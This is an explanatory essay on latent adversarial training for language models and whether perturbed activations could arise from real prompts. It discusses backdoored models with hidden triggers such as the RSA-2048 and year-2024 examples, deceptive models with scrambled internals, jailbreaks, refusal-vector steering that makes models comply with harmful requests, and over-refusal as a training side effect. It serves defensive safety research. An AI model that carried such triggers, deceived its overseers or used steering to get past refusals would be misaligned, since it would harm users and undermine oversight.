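# Off-manifold activations and over-conservatism when language models are penalized for failures in activation space

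## Background: penalizing failures at hidden states instead of at inputs

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for making neural networks behave safely on inputs that their developers never tested. The developer searches for changes to the numbers a model computes internally that lead to bad output, then trains the model to give good output despite them. Ordinary adversarial training changes the model's inputs instead. LAT can help when a failure depends on inputs that nobody can find or construct, because an internal change may trigger the same failure without the input. But many internal changes put the model into a state that no input would produce, and training against failures in such states can reduce the model's capability while preventing only failures that could never happen. This loss of capability is called over-conservatism.

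### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that recurs in LAT research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The user's text, or prompt, becomes a sequence of tokens, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector. This first vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, is the token's embedding.

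The vectors then pass through this model's 32 layers. At each token position, a layer computes an output from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds the output to the vector at that position. The running total at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

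An activation, or hidden state, is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token position. A prompt of *s* tokens gives an *s* × *d* array of numbers at each layer, where *d* is the length of the vector. In Llama-2-7B, where *d* is 4,096, a 100-token prompt gives 409,600 numbers per layer. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights, the billions of numbers that fix what each layer computes, change only during training.

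Tokens are discrete, so even the smallest change to a prompt changes a whole token, whereas an activation can be changed by any amount in any direction.

### The two training objectives

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. A failure penalty is a loss that applies when the model produces an unacceptable output. Adversarial training applies this penalty at the worst input that a search can find near each training example.

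To compare this with the latent version, cut the model in two at some layer. Let *f* be the part that maps an input to the activations at that layer, and *g* the part that maps those activations to an output, so that the whole model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). Write *y*ᵢ for the desired output on training example *x*ᵢ, 𝓛 for the loss, and θ for all the weights in *f* and *g*. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the ordinary objective in essentially this form:

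$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

The latent objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The two lines differ only in that the first adds the perturbation δ to the input of *f*, while the second adds it to the activations that *f* outputs. The norm ‖δ‖ (often the Euclidean length) measures the size of the perturbation, and the developer chooses the limit ε. The perturbation region is the set of all activations within ε of *f*(*x*ᵢ), and the method computes its penalty over this set.

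In practice, training alternates between two steps. First, with the weights fixed, a search procedure called the adversary computes how the loss changes with each entry of δ, moves δ slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and shortens it to length ε if it is longer than that. The adversary repeats this several times. Then the training procedure holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that δ. Each new batch of examples gets a fresh δ.

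The input version is straightforward for images, since a pixel's value can change slightly. It is awkward for text, because the search for δ needs small changes and tokens do not allow them. One option is to search over whole tokens, which is slow. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) compared its latent method with a defense that searches for adversarial token sequences, and the token search needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model. Another option is to perturb the embeddings, which amounts to LAT at the earliest possible layer.

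Speed is a side benefit, though. Casper and colleagues observe that a model's successive layers represent its input in an increasingly compressed and abstract form, and they hypothesize that failures which are hard to elicit with an input are easier to elicit at that level. They say explicitly that they are not concerned with attackers who have access to the activations. The perturbations stand in for inputs that the developer failed to anticipate, and a failure under perturbation matters only as evidence about failures on inputs.

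A short argument shows why they can serve as stand-ins. Suppose some real prompt *x*′, with the same number of tokens as *x*ᵢ, has activations within ε of *f*(*x*ᵢ). Then the difference *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*ᵢ) is one of the perturbations available to the adversary, and so

$$\max_{x':\ \|f(x')-f(x_i)\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x')),\,y_i\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

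The left side is the worst loss on any real prompt in the region, and the right side is the worst loss on any activation in the region. Reducing the right side therefore lowers the upper bound on the left, even if nobody ever finds *x*′. This requires the desired output *y*ᵢ to suit *x*′ as well, which is plausible when *y*ᵢ is a refusal and both prompts are harmful requests, but much less so when they are two different questions about history. The bound holds for the true maximum but only roughly for the loss that a gradient search finds, because the search does not prove that its perturbation is the worst.

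Casper and colleagues note in a footnote that the map from one layer to the next is not typically surjective, so there are some activations that no input produces. They count this as an advantage because it lets the method go beyond the failures that developers have already identified. But wherever the right side of the inequality is high and the left side is already low, training reduces capability to lower a number that has no bearing on what the model does with real prompts.

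### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The latent objective above describes an untargeted attack. The adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the desired output least likely, regardless of what the model outputs instead. Suppose the prompt asks for bomb-making instructions and the desired output is a refusal. The adversary succeeds whether the model produces the instructions or a string of commas.

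In a targeted attack the developer supplies a specific bad output, written *ỹ*, and the adversary looks for the perturbation that makes this output most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The weight update then raises the probability of the good output under that perturbation. The method needs a dataset of triples: a prompt, a harmless completion and a harmful one. Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks and left targeted ones to future work, which Sheshadri and colleagues took up a few months later. Because the adversary and the model are optimized for different completions, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt's token positions. They perturbed several layers at once, each with its own limit ε. In their experiments on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse),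 they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

To use a targeted attack, a developer must know roughly what the bad behavior looks like, but not what triggers it. This requirement is reasonable for bomb-making instructions but harder to meet for failures that nobody has thought of. Untargeted attacks cover more of those failures.

The choice between an untargeted and a targeted loss also matters for over-conservatism. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019), one of the essays from which the method grew, aims for a model that always behaves "acceptably". This standard is deliberately lax. It counts honest mistakes as acceptable, and also failing to do anything interesting. An untargeted loss is far stricter, since it penalizes a perturbed model for getting a date wrong or becoming incoherent, neither of which is a safety failure. A targeted loss stays closer to the original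 idea because the adversary looks only for states that lead to the specified harm. But the adversary can still find harmful states that no prompt can produce.

### A trigger that nobody can write

The standard argument for penalizing failures at hidden states is an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. In the example, a model behaves very badly when its input contains both primes and well on every other input. The model can easily recognize the primes by multiplying two numbers in its input and comparing the result with RSA-2048, so it doesn't have to factor anything.

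Adversarial training on inputs cannot catch this model. Even with a complete understanding of how the model works, the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce an input on which it misbehaves. Yet somebody may well publish the factors one day, and they will then appear in the model's input. Hubinger points out that this is one of many possible examples, since any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would create the same problem. The date is a more ordinary possibility, because a model trained on web text could pick up signs that the present is later than anything in its training data. In 2024 Hubinger and other colleagues built a model of roughly this kind, which behaved harmfully on prompts indicating that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues note that adversarial training could even strengthen this behavior. A hidden trigger is any input feature that causes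 bad behavior and is unknown to the developer. Hidden triggers planted on purpose are usually called backdoors or trojans.

The claim that nobody can write the input holds only while RSA-2048 remains unbroken. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks factoring records, listed it as unbroken on December 1, 2026. The record was then an 896-bit number from the same challenge, which Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, factored in September with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. By the site's extrapolation, RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, AI agents found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys in November, although 2048-bit keys remained secure. When a US government warning about AI and encryption caused some alarm at the start of December, the experts quoted by Geller (2026), in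 *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. If RSA-2048 is eventually factored, the same argument can be made with a longer number. Progress in factoring, if anything, strengthens the other half of the story, in which the trigger eventually arrives.

To get around this problem, *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes changing the model's internal state instead of its input. The model in training is called the Agent, and the adversary is called the Surgeon. Jermyn notes that the Surgeon doesn't need the factors, because somewhere in the middle of the Agent there must be something like a switch that records whether they have appeared, and the Surgeon only has to flip it.

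Suppose a model's early layers multiply candidate factors in the prompt and record the result along one direction of the residual stream, with a value of 0 for ordinary prompts and 6 when the product equals RSA-2048. Suppose also that the later layers produce bad output whenever the value exceeds 3. Then a perturbation along that direction with a length just over 3 triggers the bad behavior on a prompt about cake recipes, and an adversary with ε = 4 can apply it. Training can now penalize the failure without anyone factoring RSA-2048.

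A commenter on Jermyn's post noted that the attack would be harder if the model signaled a factorization with a very large activation, as it might. If the values were 600 and 300 instead of 6 and 3, an adversary confined to small changes could not flip the switch directly. It would have to find small changes to earlier activations that add up to a large one later, which might be as hard as factoring the number. Jermyn also worries that a deceptive model's internal computations could be so scrambled, in effect encrypted, that no recognizable switch exists. Jermyn proposes applying the method from early in training, before such a structure can form, but concedes that it cannot fix a model that has already become robustly deceptive.

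In the cake example's perturbed state, the switch is on while the rest of the residual stream still represents flour and eggs. Probably no prompt produces exactly that combination, because a prompt containing the two primes would leave traces of their digits elsewhere in the activations. Penalizing the state can still be worthwhile, because a real factorization would act through the same later layers. A different perturbation of equal length might garble the recipe into nonsense, and training against it would not protect anyone. Both perturbations lie in the same region, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

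### Origins, and the questions the method raises

Christiano's 2019 post *Worst-case guarantees* set out the RSA-2048 problem and the idea of relaxing the adversary's task. Instead of a concrete input, the adversary could offer a pseudo-input, a partial description of a situation, subject to conditions that keep the model's own task feasible. Hubinger developed this into relaxed adversarial training in September 2019. In June 2022 Jermyn proposed perturbing activations as a practical form of it and gave the method its present name in this literature. Researchers had been perturbing the hidden layers of image classifiers since at least 2018, mostly to resist small changes to pixels, and others had perturbed the embeddings or attention of small language models. In 2024, experiments by Casper and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues combined the safety argument with the technique in language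 models of seven or eight billion parameters. The results were encouraging enough to make the method's drawbacks worth studying.

Three questions follow from charging the penalty on hidden states.

A perturbed activation may not correspond to any input. An activation is reachable if some prompt within the model's context length (the longest text it can process) produces it exactly. An activation can be reachable even if nobody can find a prompt that produces it. For example, the state that follows a true factorization of RSA-2048 is reachable because the factors exist and would fit in a prompt, though nobody knows them. Hubinger mentions a harder case, in which nobody knows whether the trigger condition can be satisfied, so the developer cannot tell whether the bad state is reachable.

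Penalizing failures at hidden states may lower a model's scores on tests of knowledge or cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. To limit such side effects, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary conversations or penalized it for drifting from the original model's predictions on them.

The tradeoff between protection and its drawbacks depends on the perturbation size, ε, and the layer where the perturbation is applied. A larger ε improves coverage, meaning the chance that the perturbation region contains the states a hidden trigger would produce, but it also brings in more states that no input produces. The layer matters because an adversary close to the output can force the model to produce almost any word, whatever the model has learned. There is no agreed rule for choosing either setting. Both groups chose ε and the layers by trying several values, and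 Casper and colleagues concede that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to select in a principled way.

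## Whether any prompt produces a perturbed activation exactly

Latent adversarial training shifts the activations of a real prompt. The strictest test of whether the shifted activations could occur in use is whether some prompt produces them exactly. Almost no perturbation passes this test, and there is a short proof of this for several kinds of perturbation. But the test is so strict that failing it is weak evidence that a penalty is wasted.

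### The reachable set

Let 𝒱 be a model's vocabulary and *K* its context length. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, defines the set of all prompts, and its size, as

$$\mathcal{S}=\bigcup_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{V}^k,\qquad |\mathcal{S}|=\sum_{k=1}^{K}|\mathcal{V}|^k$$

Write *F*(*s*) for the vector that the model computes at some chosen layer, at the last token position of prompt *s*. The reachable set at that layer is the set of all these vectors:

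$$R=\{F(s): s\in\mathcal{S}\}\subset\mathbb{R}^d$$

Considering only the last position loses no generality, because the model computes the vector at each position from only the tokens up to that position. For example, the vector at position 7 is also the last-position vector of the prompt made up of the first seven tokens.

The reachable set is finite. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens and a context length of 4,096, so it accepts about 10¹⁸⁴⁵³ prompts and has at most that many reachable activations per layer. Finitely many points take up no volume in a 4,096-dimensional space, so an activation shifted by a random vector from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, has zero probability of landing on a reachable activation. The same is true of any model with a finite set of inputs.

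A prompt can cause the same behavior as a particular activation even if no prompt produces that activation, because a model has only tens of thousands of possible next tokens and a great many activations lead to each one. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the engineering study of how to drive a system to a desired state, and applied it to the tokens a model outputs. They searched for short prefixes to Wikipedia passages that would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. With prefixes of at most ten tokens, they succeeded at least 97% of the time for the true next token, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model already ranked highest. Longer outputs are harder to reach, and *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) points out that a limit on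 prompt length also limits which output sequences a model can produce.

### Each reachable activation belongs to one prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, the map from prompts to activations is injective, meaning that no two prompts give the same activation. The probability is over the random initialization of the weights, and the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

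The proof treats the weights θ as the variable and holds the prompts fixed. For two different prompts *s* and *s*′, consider the squared distance between their activations:

$$h(\theta)=\|F(s;\theta)-F(s';\theta)\|^2$$

A transformer combines additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations, so *h* is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, *x*² + *y*² − 1 is zero only on a circle, and a random point in the plane has probability zero of lying on that circle.

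To show that *h* is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the weights, called a witness, that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, the witness can be a model that passes embeddings through unchanged. If they differ earlier, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) can copy the first differing token to the last position. So the weights at which the two prompts collide have no volume, and random initialization has zero probability of landing on them. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, with probability one no pair collides. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent cannot move weights initially spread over a volume onto a set that has none.

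The proof requires smooth activation functions inside the layers, and all 18 model families that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama-2 and Llama-3, use them. It also requires real numbers of unlimited precision. Von Strauss extends the result to each layer separately and to the optimizers that developers use in practice, but notes that the guarantee doesn't cover clipping or low-precision training, both of which are common.

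The precision requirement matters in principle because some long prompts must share an activation in 16-bit arithmetic. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more prompts than that at a length of 4,199 tokens.

Nobody is likely to find two prompts with the same activation by accident. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its activations was below 0.000001. They found no collisions in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. Von Strauss also found no collisions in full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers.

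Injectivity means that a reachable activation identifies its prompt, which gives a way to test for reachability. It does not by itself make any activation unreachable. SipIt, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, takes the activations at every position of an unknown prompt. At position 1 it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one gives the observed vector. It then fixes that token and moves to position 2. A prompt of *T* tokens needs at most *T* × |𝒱| trials, where a naive search over whole prompts could need |𝒱|ᵀ. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average.

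SipIt also tolerates some noise. If the two closest candidate vectors at a position are Δ apart and noise has moved the observed vector by less than Δ/2, the true token's vector is still the nearest, so the algorithm still finds it.

### Steering vectors almost never lead to a reachable activation

Activation steering controls a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. Subtracting a vector that represents refusal, for instance, makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Steering resembles a LAT perturbation, except that it uses the same vector at every position. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt produces the activations that steering does. They write the steered activation at position *i* as

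$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i;\theta)+\lambda v$$

Here *F* takes the earlier activations and the current token as inputs, *v* is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength. The paper proves three theorems, each for a different way of choosing *v*.

The simplest case is a random *v*. If the weights and *v* both come from distributions with a density, the probability that a steered activation equals the activation of any prompt, at any position, is zero. The proof replaces *h* with a function of the weights and the steering vector together (with λ set to 1):

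$$g(\theta,v)=\|F(r'_{<k},s'_k;\theta)-F(\tilde r_{<i},s_i;\theta)-v\|^2$$

The function *g* is also real-analytic. At *v* = 0 it reduces to *h*, which is nonzero somewhere, so *g* is nonzero somewhere too. The set of zeros of *g* therefore has zero volume.

In practice, researchers usually compute a steering vector as a difference of means rather than choosing it at random. They average the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. The weights then determine both *v* and the activations that *v* is added to, so the sum could in principle always equal an activation that some prompt produces. This happens when each set contains one prompt, because the vector is then *F*(*s*′) − *F*(*s*), and adding it to *F*(*s*) gives *F*(*s*′) for every possible setting of the weights.

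The difference-of-means theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. It also requires that some prompt in one set differ in length from some prompt in the other, and that within each set, no position have the same token in every prompt. Under these conditions, Mishra and colleagues construct witnesses, mostly models with nearly all weights set to zero, and the probability of a match is again zero.

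They regard the conditions as true of any practical pair of sets. Taken literally, the condition on tokens fails for chat models, because their software wraps every prompt in the same template, so all prompts begin with the same token. But the proof appears to need only a weaker condition, which excludes the case where all prompts in one set share a token and all prompts in the other share a different one. A template common to both sets cancels out in the subtraction.

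An adversary can choose *v* so that one steered activation exactly matches a real one. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match then fails at the next position with probability one, because one fixed vector cannot equal the difference between the two prompts' activations at both positions.

This last theorem does not apply to LAT, whose adversary can choose a different vector for each position. It could add exactly *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*), the difference between the activations of two whole prompts, and so reproduce the activations of *x*′. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) relies on the same fact when it rewrites the effect of an added instruction as a change to activations that varies from token to token. Some nonzero perturbations therefore lead to reachable activations, but there are only finitely many for any given prompt, and nothing makes a search for higher loss stop exactly on one. The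 theorems for random and difference-of-means vectors don't strictly cover such a search either, but their conclusion very probably holds for it.

### Searching for a prompt that matches

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Qwen-2.5 model with half a billion parameters, and a Gemma 3 model with one billion. They steered each model with a refusal vector and with a vector for an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each vector.

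They first ran SipIt, which recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models. On steered activations it failed at the first token every time, because no token in the vocabulary gave a vector anywhere near the observed one. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so trying the whole vocabulary there rules out every prompt, of any length, whose activations match from the start. It does not rule out a prompt with extra text in front, whose later activations might match.

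Mishra and colleagues next took the nearest token at each position, even though it did not match. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise came close. The models then answered the reconstructed prompts as they would without steering. Increasing the steering strength did not change the nearest tokens much. The researchers call this surprising and take it as a sign that steering shifts activations in unnatural ways.

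Geometry may explain most of it. For shifts below half the gap between candidates, the SipIt noise theorem already guarantees this outcome. For larger shifts, let *a* be the vector for the true token and *b* the vector for another token. The steered vector *a* + λ*v* stays closer to *a* than to *b* as long as

$$\|a-b\|^2+2\lambda\, v\cdot(a-b) > 0$$

Only the component of *v* along the line between the two tokens matters here, and in a space of thousands of dimensions a long *v* can be almost perpendicular to all such lines. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes the same geometry at the embedding layer, where each token is the nearest one to infinitely many continuous vectors. So recovering the original prompt is weak evidence of how far the steered activation has moved or what the model will do.

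Mishra and colleagues tested longer prompts by putting 1 to 64 example exchanges before the request, each pairing a harmful request with a compliant answer. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often complied, much as it does under steering. But its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance stayed roughly flat or rose slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector work through different internal mechanisms. The measurement only partly supports this, because a long prefix changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, so the total distance would grow even if the examples also shifted activations along the refusal direction.

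In a smaller, cleaner test, Mishra and colleagues instructed the same Llama model to copy out the steered answer word for word. It did, but its activations at those positions still did not match the steered ones. They acknowledge that these searches cannot prove that no matching prompt exists, because there are too many prompts to try.

They tested seven models on 572 harmful requests with no attack, with a simple text attack and with steering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied at a rate of 0.038 with no attack, 0.928 under the text attack and 0.990 under steering. For a version of the same model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT, the rates were 0.000, 0.000 and 0.910. LAT had removed the failure that this text attack exposes but left the model almost as easy to steer as before. Someone who tested the LAT model only with steering would have concluded that the training had hardly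 worked.

The comparison is limited because it involves only one text attack, and others might still succeed. The scoring also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so an incoherent answer from a steered model would have counted.

### Why this does not conflict with surjectivity

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that the layers of modern transformers are surjective, so every array of activations, perturbed or not, comes from some input. This seems to contradict what Mishra and colleagues proved.

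Their proof is also short. In most current models, each part of a layer normalizes its input, computes something from the result and adds this to the original input:

$$y = x+u(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Normalization (LN) limits the length of the vector, so the added term *u*(LN(*x*)) has length at most some fixed *M*. Producing a target *y* requires an *x* with *x* = *y* − *u*(LN(*x*)). The right side always lies within a ball of radius ‖*y*‖ + *M* around the origin. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point, which here is the required *x*. The same argument works for whole sequences of vectors, and chaining the layers extends it to the full model.

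The two results concern different inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab let the input be any list of vectors, but they note that a user can only supply vectors from the model's lookup table. They used gradient descent to search for input vectors that make GPT-2 output each of 45 chosen texts: 20 sentences from 2025 news articles and 25 strings of random words. The search succeeded for all 45, but the vectors it found need not be the embeddings of any tokens.

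Their theorem also corrects a detail in the case for LAT. Some activations are unreachable in pre-norm transformers such as Llama-2 because the vocabulary is finite, rather than because the map from one layer to the next is typically not surjective, as Casper and colleagues wrote. The theorem shows that this map is surjective in these models, so a large enough perturbation of the embeddings could produce any state that perturbing a middle layer produces. Perturbing the middle layer may still help because a small perturbation is enough there.

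### How little an exact mismatch proves

Adding a billionth to one of the 4,096 numbers in an ordinary prompt's activations leaves the model's output practically unchanged. But in exact arithmetic, it is very unlikely that any prompt produces the resulting activations. A test that requires an exact match would therefore almost certainly reject this perturbation, just as it would reject one that turns the answer into gibberish.

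Even a prompt's own activations can fail an exact-match test, because software usually processes prompts in batches, and the same prompt gives slightly different numbers depending on what else is in the batch. Mishra and colleagues ran into this with SipIt. They accepted a token as a match when its activation was about ten times closer to the target than the next best token's, and confirmed on single inputs that the true distance was zero.

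The exact test also doesn't distinguish between the two perturbations in the RSA-2048 example. The one that flips the switch and the one that garbles the cake recipe probably both fail the test, but only the first is worth penalizing.

A prompt can reproduce an activation's effect on later layers even if no prompt produces the activation itself. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found text that reproduces the effect of an "answer in German" steering vector almost perfectly. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove an exact version for a single attention head. Appending a token to a prompt changes the head's output at later positions. Under a mild condition on the head's weights, adding some vector to the activation of an existing token causes exactly the same change. The proof assumes that all other activations stay fixed, and the paper does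 not claim that the result extends to a whole model. But the result shows how a later component can receive the same information from a state that no prompt produces as from one that a prompt does produce.

For a single activation, the finite number of reachable points in a vast space doesn't show that activations within a small distance of one are rare. Dividing a 4,096-dimensional space by the sign of each coordinate gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ regions, or about 10¹²³³. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10¹²³⁶ prompts of 263 tokens, roughly a page of text. If their activations were spread evenly, every region would contain about 650 of them.

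Two activations with the same sign pattern can still be far apart, so volume gives a finer count. Jiang and Haghtalab show that a transformer's layers together can move the vector at a position by at most a fixed distance, so every reachable activation lies within a ball of some radius *ρ*. Suppose each reachable activation is surrounded by a smaller ball of radius *ρ*/10. Covering the large ball takes at least 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ small ones, and the number of possible prompts exceeds this minimum at a length of 872 tokens. For small balls of radius *ρ*/100, the corresponding length is 1,744 tokens. Many current models accept far longer prompts.

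The same count does give an answer for short prompts. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and balls of radius *ρ*/10 around their activations cover less than one part in 10³⁶²⁶ of the volume. Counting also helps with whole arrays of activations, which are what LAT perturbs. Each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by 50,000 but the number of sign patterns by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, so for prompts of any one length, nearly all combined patterns contain no prompt's activations. But a perturbation region is a small neighborhood around one real prompt's activations, and the emptiness of the whole space doesn't determine how many other prompts have activations in that neighborhood.

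Even a large number of prompts may produce activations that are poorly spread. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a bound for two prompts that begin with the same long text, continue with different passages of equal length and end in the same token. The distance between the model's outputs on them is at most a constant times the length of the differing passage divided by the length of the shared text. If 10 tokens differ after 10,000 shared ones, the bound is a thousandth of the constant. Many of the prompts in the count above could therefore have activations that are crowded together, leaving large gaps elsewhere. Whether a perturbed activation is near a reachable one depends on where the reachable ones lie, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

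## Looser tests: distance, density and natural behavior

To learn which failures under perturbation matter, a developer needs a test that some perturbed activations can pass. Researchers use three such tests, all weaker than requiring an exact match. A distance test measures how far an activation lies from the nearest real one. A density test computes the activation's probability under a distribution fitted to real activations. A behavior test checks whether the later layers and the output behave as they do on real prompts. An activation that fails any of these may be called off-manifold, but it can fail one test and pass another, so the term means little unless the writer names the test.

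### Distance to the nearest real activation

As before, let 𝒮 be the set of all prompts and *F*(*s*) the activation of prompt *s*. The distance from an activation *a* to the nearest reachable one is

$$\Delta(a)=\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\|a-F(s)\|$$

The activation is near-reachable if Δ(*a*) is at most a stated threshold τ. In practice a developer takes the minimum over a sample of prompts, which can overestimate Δ(*a*) but never underestimate it. A result at or below τ therefore proves that *a* is near-reachable, while a result above τ may mean only that the sample lacked the right prompt.

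The obvious threshold, τ = ε, is useless for LAT, because every state in the perturbation region passes.

A more informative threshold might come from how far an activation can move before the output changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations *A* and *B* of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token position. They replaced *A* with points on the straight line to *B* and measured how far the model's final activation moved:

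$$d(\alpha)=\|F_{A}(A)-F_{A}(A+\alpha(B-A))\|$$

Here *F*<sub>A</sub> is the rest of the model, running on the first prompt, and α goes from 0 to 1. For prompts with different meanings, the final activation hardly moved near either end of the line and jumped in between. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from books, the jump was steeper in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and grew steeper during training. Untrained models showed almost no jump. The group saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Most measurements are from the first layer, and a check at layer 7 of one model gave a smoother curve.

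A shift can change an activation's length, which could account for part of the shift's effect. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) removes this factor by rotating an activation toward a chosen direction while keeping its length constant. It also reports that the flat areas are more pronounced when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement.

Perturbations that stay inside a stable region cause no new failures, so there is little to penalize. To cause one, the adversary has to push the activation across a boundary, which can be close. If ordinary activations are typically 20 units apart and the perturbation that garbles the cake recipe is 3 units long, the perturbed activation passes any sensible distance test but fails a behavior test, because the model doesn't behave similarly on ordinary prompts.

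### Probability under a fitted distribution

Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, which plain distance ignores. A density test fits a probability distribution *p* to a sample of real activations and passes *a* if −log *p*(*a*) is below a cutoff. The developer might set the cutoff so that 99% of real activations outside the sample pass. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ,

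$$-\log p(a)=\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)+\text{const}$$

The square root of (*a* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − μ) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in standard deviations. Suppose real activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. If a real activation is moved by 1 along the narrow direction, the moved activation is still within 1 unit of a real one, so it passes a distance test with τ = 2. But it has shifted by ten standard deviations, so it almost certainly fails the density test.

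Fitting a distribution takes a lot of data because the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096-dimensional activations. So researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and keep only those. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, kept 200 directions and added a penalty for whatever lay outside them.

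The developer also has to choose a family of distributions, and a bad choice can make the density test accept activations unlike any real ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week. The average activations for the seven days lie in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. A single Gaussian fitted to such a loop has its highest density in the middle, so an activation there passes the density test even though it is too far from any real activation to pass the distance test.

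Even when the data are Gaussian, the point of highest density can be far from nearly all samples. In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about 64 units away from it.

For hidden triggers, the choice of sample matters more than the choice of distribution family. If no sampled prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, the switch direction is 0 throughout the sample, and its estimated variance is 0. A Gaussian fitted to that sample gives zero density to the state that a true factorization would produce, so that state fails the density test even though it is reachable in the strictest sense.

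### Natural behavior in later layers and outputs

Let *P*(*a*) be the model's probabilities for the next token when *a* replaces an activation, and *P*(*s*) its probabilities on prompt *s*. The simplest behavior test is

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}} D\big(P(a),P(s)\big)\le\tau$$

where *D* measures the difference between two probability distributions. A stricter version also compares the activations in later layers. Neither version assumes anything about the shape of activation space, but the developer has to choose which outputs to compare and on which prompts.

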